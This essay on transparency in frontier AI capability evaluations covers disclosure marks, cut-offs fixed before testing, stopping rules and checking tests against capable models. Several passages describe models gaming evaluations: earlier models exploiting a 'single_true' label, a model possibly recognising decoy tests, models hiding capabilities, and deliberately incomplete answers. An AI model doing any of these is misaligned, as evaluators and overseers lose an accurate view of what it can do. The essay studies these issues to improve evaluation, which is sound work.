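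Some of these seemingly minor details can reverse a finding. When OpenAI gave o3 a set of virology questions in 2025, it used a format with one right answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which built the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every right answer (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). In that format o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, so the easier format had hidden the improvement.

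OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as successes also reversed a result for Astra. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, the model scored 63.3 percent without this adjustment and 90 percent with it, against a cut-off of 80. The gap implies about 16 refused or deliberately incomplete answers. On its own tests, SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which here would give

38 / (60 − 16) ≈ 0.86

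A rater who copied only the raw score would put Astra below the cut-off, while both adjustments put it above.

### Marks and disagreements

Each entry gets one of three marks. "Public" means that anyone can read it. "Private but reviewed" means that a named outsider saw the entry itself and has published a view on it. Anthropic's policy sets a good standard for these reviews, which is that the reviewer should state whether the redactions are justified and whether any of them relate to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the company. Everything else is "absent", including a cut-off score that a company says it has but hasn't shown to anyone. This is harsh on a company that does have one, but outsiders can't check whether it exists.

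The marks measure how much has been disclosed about a test, not how good the test is. Even a worthless test can be public at every step, so doubts about a test's quality should go in a note beside its entry.

Two people should fill in the table separately. The procedure Reed and colleagues used to compare three companies' reports with a list of criteria is worth copying. For most tests, two analysts made independent judgments and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the differences, settled a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment. To help others trust the table, I would also publish the first marks along with the final ones and let a company's comment change a mark only if it cites a document.

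### Three worked rows

| Entry | Eticas: disclosure of personal data | OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | Anthropic: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Public: data that a user enters reaches another party | Public: attackers misuse the model, or it attacks unprompted | Public: rapid AI progress brings other threats sooner |
| Threshold | Public: severity bands | Public: two conditions | Public: replacement or dramatic acceleration |
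| Test | Public: DecodingTrust | Public: benchmarks and attacks on real software | Private but reviewed: capability index and internal records |
| Elicitation conditions | Public: zero, one or three examples | Public: tools, effort and helper agents | Private but reviewed: choices behind the estimate |
| Cut-off score | Public: 60% for the top severity | Absent | Public: twice the earlier pace |
| Date fixed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
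| Result | Public: 0%, 51% and 84% | Public: Astra's scores and working attacks | Private but reviewed: just under 2 |
| Decision | Absent: a grade, but no action | Public: Critical on September 1, release on September 3 | Public: not met as of August |
| Source | Eticas paper, July 2026 | Framework version 2, system card, announcements | Policy version 3.4, August risk report, METR's October assessment |

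The better mark for Anthropic's test is "private but reviewed", because the entry records the test behind the decision, and Anthropic used particular evidence that METR examined. Raters are still likely to disagree. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide, so one rater might mark the entry "absent".

Anthropic's current wording took effect on July 8, but it did not specify the index or the baseline. Because these were not chosen in advance, the omission counts against the date instead.

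### Counting complete chains

Of the 24 entries, 16 are public (67 percent), and 19 are public or reviewed (79 percent). None of the three chains is complete, and in every row a company or auditor could still have chosen the scale or the cut-off after seeing the results. The 79 percent figure alone could therefore mislead a reader into thinking the documents were nearly complete.

Adding the three missing dates would raise the average to 92 percent, but it would complete only Anthropic's chain, and only if private entries count. Outsiders still couldn't recalculate Anthropic's result. A fair report therefore gives the fraction of complete chains twice, once counting only public entries and once including reviewed entries. It also shows how many rows have each entry. Here, all three rows have a threshold, two have a cut-off and none has a date.

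Each document also needs its own fraction. Suppose a taxonomy has 70 risks, 35 of them with complete chains, and a company's framework has four thresholds, none with a complete chain. Pooling them gives a score of 47 percent (35 out of 74), which describes neither document and hides that the most severe dangers have no complete chains. The report should list the incomplete chains for catastrophic risks by name.

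### Reporting standards

The most developed proposal for filling the gaps is STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge and skills. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, each earning full, half or no credit. The criteria cover nearly every entry in the table, including the scores that would rule a capability in or out, whether the company set those scores before the test, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

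The procedure should take only a modest amount of work, because a company that ran its tests properly already has most of the information. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

The best evidence on STREAM comes from Reed and colleagues, who applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria fully or in part, so most of the standard is feasible. But no report stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions or gave full details of elicitation.

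When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results for Gemini, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Better reporting would have given readers this comparison, but we don't yet know whether such reporting makes companies more careful.

### Fixing the cut-off in public or under seal

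All three rows lack a cut-off announced before testing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that developers should agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, not debate them while running it. If the company uses several tests, it also needs a rule for combining their results. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets three of five conditions. One of the conditions is a gain of at least 30 percentage points in a novice uplift trial.

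OpenAI's biology tests show why the rule for combining test results matters. Astra scored above the cut-off on three of the four tests for the High level, after adjustment for refusals, and below it on the fourth. OpenAI sensibly treated the model as High, but it didn't say how many of the four would have been enough.

If a company doesn't want to publish its cut-off, it can give an outside reviewer a sealed file containing the number. The reviewer confirms the date and opens the file after the test, whatever the result. The company can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that anyone can recompute once the file is open. The file should also contain a long random string, or someone could work out the cut-off early by trying every percentage from 0 to 100 until the code matched.

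The main drawback is less flexibility, since a company that changes its mind has to do so openly. Reed and colleagues reduce this problem by asking only for an indicative set of results, which the company may reinterpret if it learns something new. Medicine and the social sciences have long used preregistration to stop researchers from changing their criteria after seeing the results, but it has no comparable track record yet in decisions about AI models.

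### Safeguards on, safeguards off, and when to stop

Reporting results with and without safeguards documents the elicitation conditions and helps explain the decision. Bowen and colleagues tried this on four older models, with illustrative limits of 60 percent for chemistry knowledge and 20 percent for compliance with dangerous requests. GPT-4o exceeded both limits. OpenAI's o1 exceeded only the first, so it looked suitable for release through a controlled service, provided nobody could steal its weights.

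This demonstrates the format more than it validates the limits, which Bowen and colleagues call arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55 percent, so a knowledge limit of 50 percent would have put it in the more capable group. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they had to use questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. A company would need a second round of testing and secure access to an unprotected model. This is practical for frontier models, since SecureBio tested Astra both without its refusal training and in two protected configurations.

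Martino Lena proposes that companies disclose their judgment calls, which would add another missing condition, the rule for when to stop testing. Astra's attack on a browser shows how much this rule can matter. If the testers had stopped at its first success, they would have had no attack on the public release. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a similar effect at the UK AI Security Institute. Without a cap on tokens, models would succeed so often that the institute could no longer estimate their time horizons reliably.

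Stopping rules also protect against repeated tries for a good result. Under Larkfield's rule of two breaches in twenty networks, a model able to breach one network in five passes about 7 percent of the time. If the engineers can build new networks after a failure and stop at the first pass, then over three rounds the chance rises to

1 − (0.93)³ ≈ 0.20

Writing down a stopping rule takes almost no effort, though a company may worry about revealing its testing methods. Nobody has yet tried Martino Lena's wider scheme, so the only evidence for it is cases like these.

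### Trying the test on a model that has the capability

None of these proposals shows whether a test would catch a dangerous model. The direct way to find out is to run the test on a model known to have the capability. Doing so supports the test and cut-off entries and gives initial evidence of the miss rate, which Larkfield could only guess.

Astra now makes this possible in cybersecurity. It completed only about 40 percent of the challenges in each of ExploitGym, the newer version of ExploitBench and Irregular's FrontierCyber. A 50 percent cut-off, which might have sounded reasonable for any of these tests, would have missed a model that OpenAI rates Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty, which is more useful for setting a cut-off than the total. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the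 hard ones and none of the hardest group.

One known case can show that a cut-off is bad, but not that it is good. A test that catches the only capable model available could still have a detection rate as low as 5 percent, by the method used for Larkfield's zero scores. Later models may also fail in different ways, for example by hiding what they can do.

OpenAI's decoy test does something similar for propensity. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can catch a model, but Astra could still have scored zero because it recognized the decoys.

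What it takes to check a test depends on the danger the test covers. A company that already has a Critical cyber model needs only a secure place to run it. But nobody should build a model that can design novel pathogens just to check a test. A safer substitute is to train a model in a harmless but difficult skill, teach it to hide that skill, and see whether the testers find it.

### Secrecy, training to the test and tests that date

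Companies can reasonably object that publishing the questions and answers from dangerous tests would help attackers. The objection applies less to other details. OpenAI published the cut-offs for all of its current biology tests on Astra, and a figure such as 31 percent on a virology test would not help someone make a weapon. For details that must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues would give a company credit if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the report.

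The weak point is the reviewer, who needs expertise, time and independence. SecureBio follows a published standard for independent evaluators, AEF-1, and has released its reports separately from the developers'. It had eight days with the pre-release version of GPT-5.5, with the biological content filters off. That is enough time to run prepared tests but leaves little to investigate a surprising result.

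Developers may also be tempted to train for a published test or to stop just short of a published cut-off. Setting the cut-off first and letting an outsider choose new questions afterward addresses both problems. OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench shows that using new questions is practical. A company can still publish one sample question, which reveals far less than the whole set.

The hardest objection is that tests become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on evaluations that were meant to last for years but are "saturated in months". Setting cut-offs for one model at a time and giving each result an expiry date deals with most of this problem.

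When a company replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same model at least once. OpenAI did this in biology, where it reported Astra's scores on two retiring tests and three new ones. It also explained that one of the old tests was flawed because a software label included the phrase "single_true", which some earlier versions of the model had used to work out how many correct answers to look for. In cybersecurity, OpenAI skipped the final run that would have linked the old and new series of scores.
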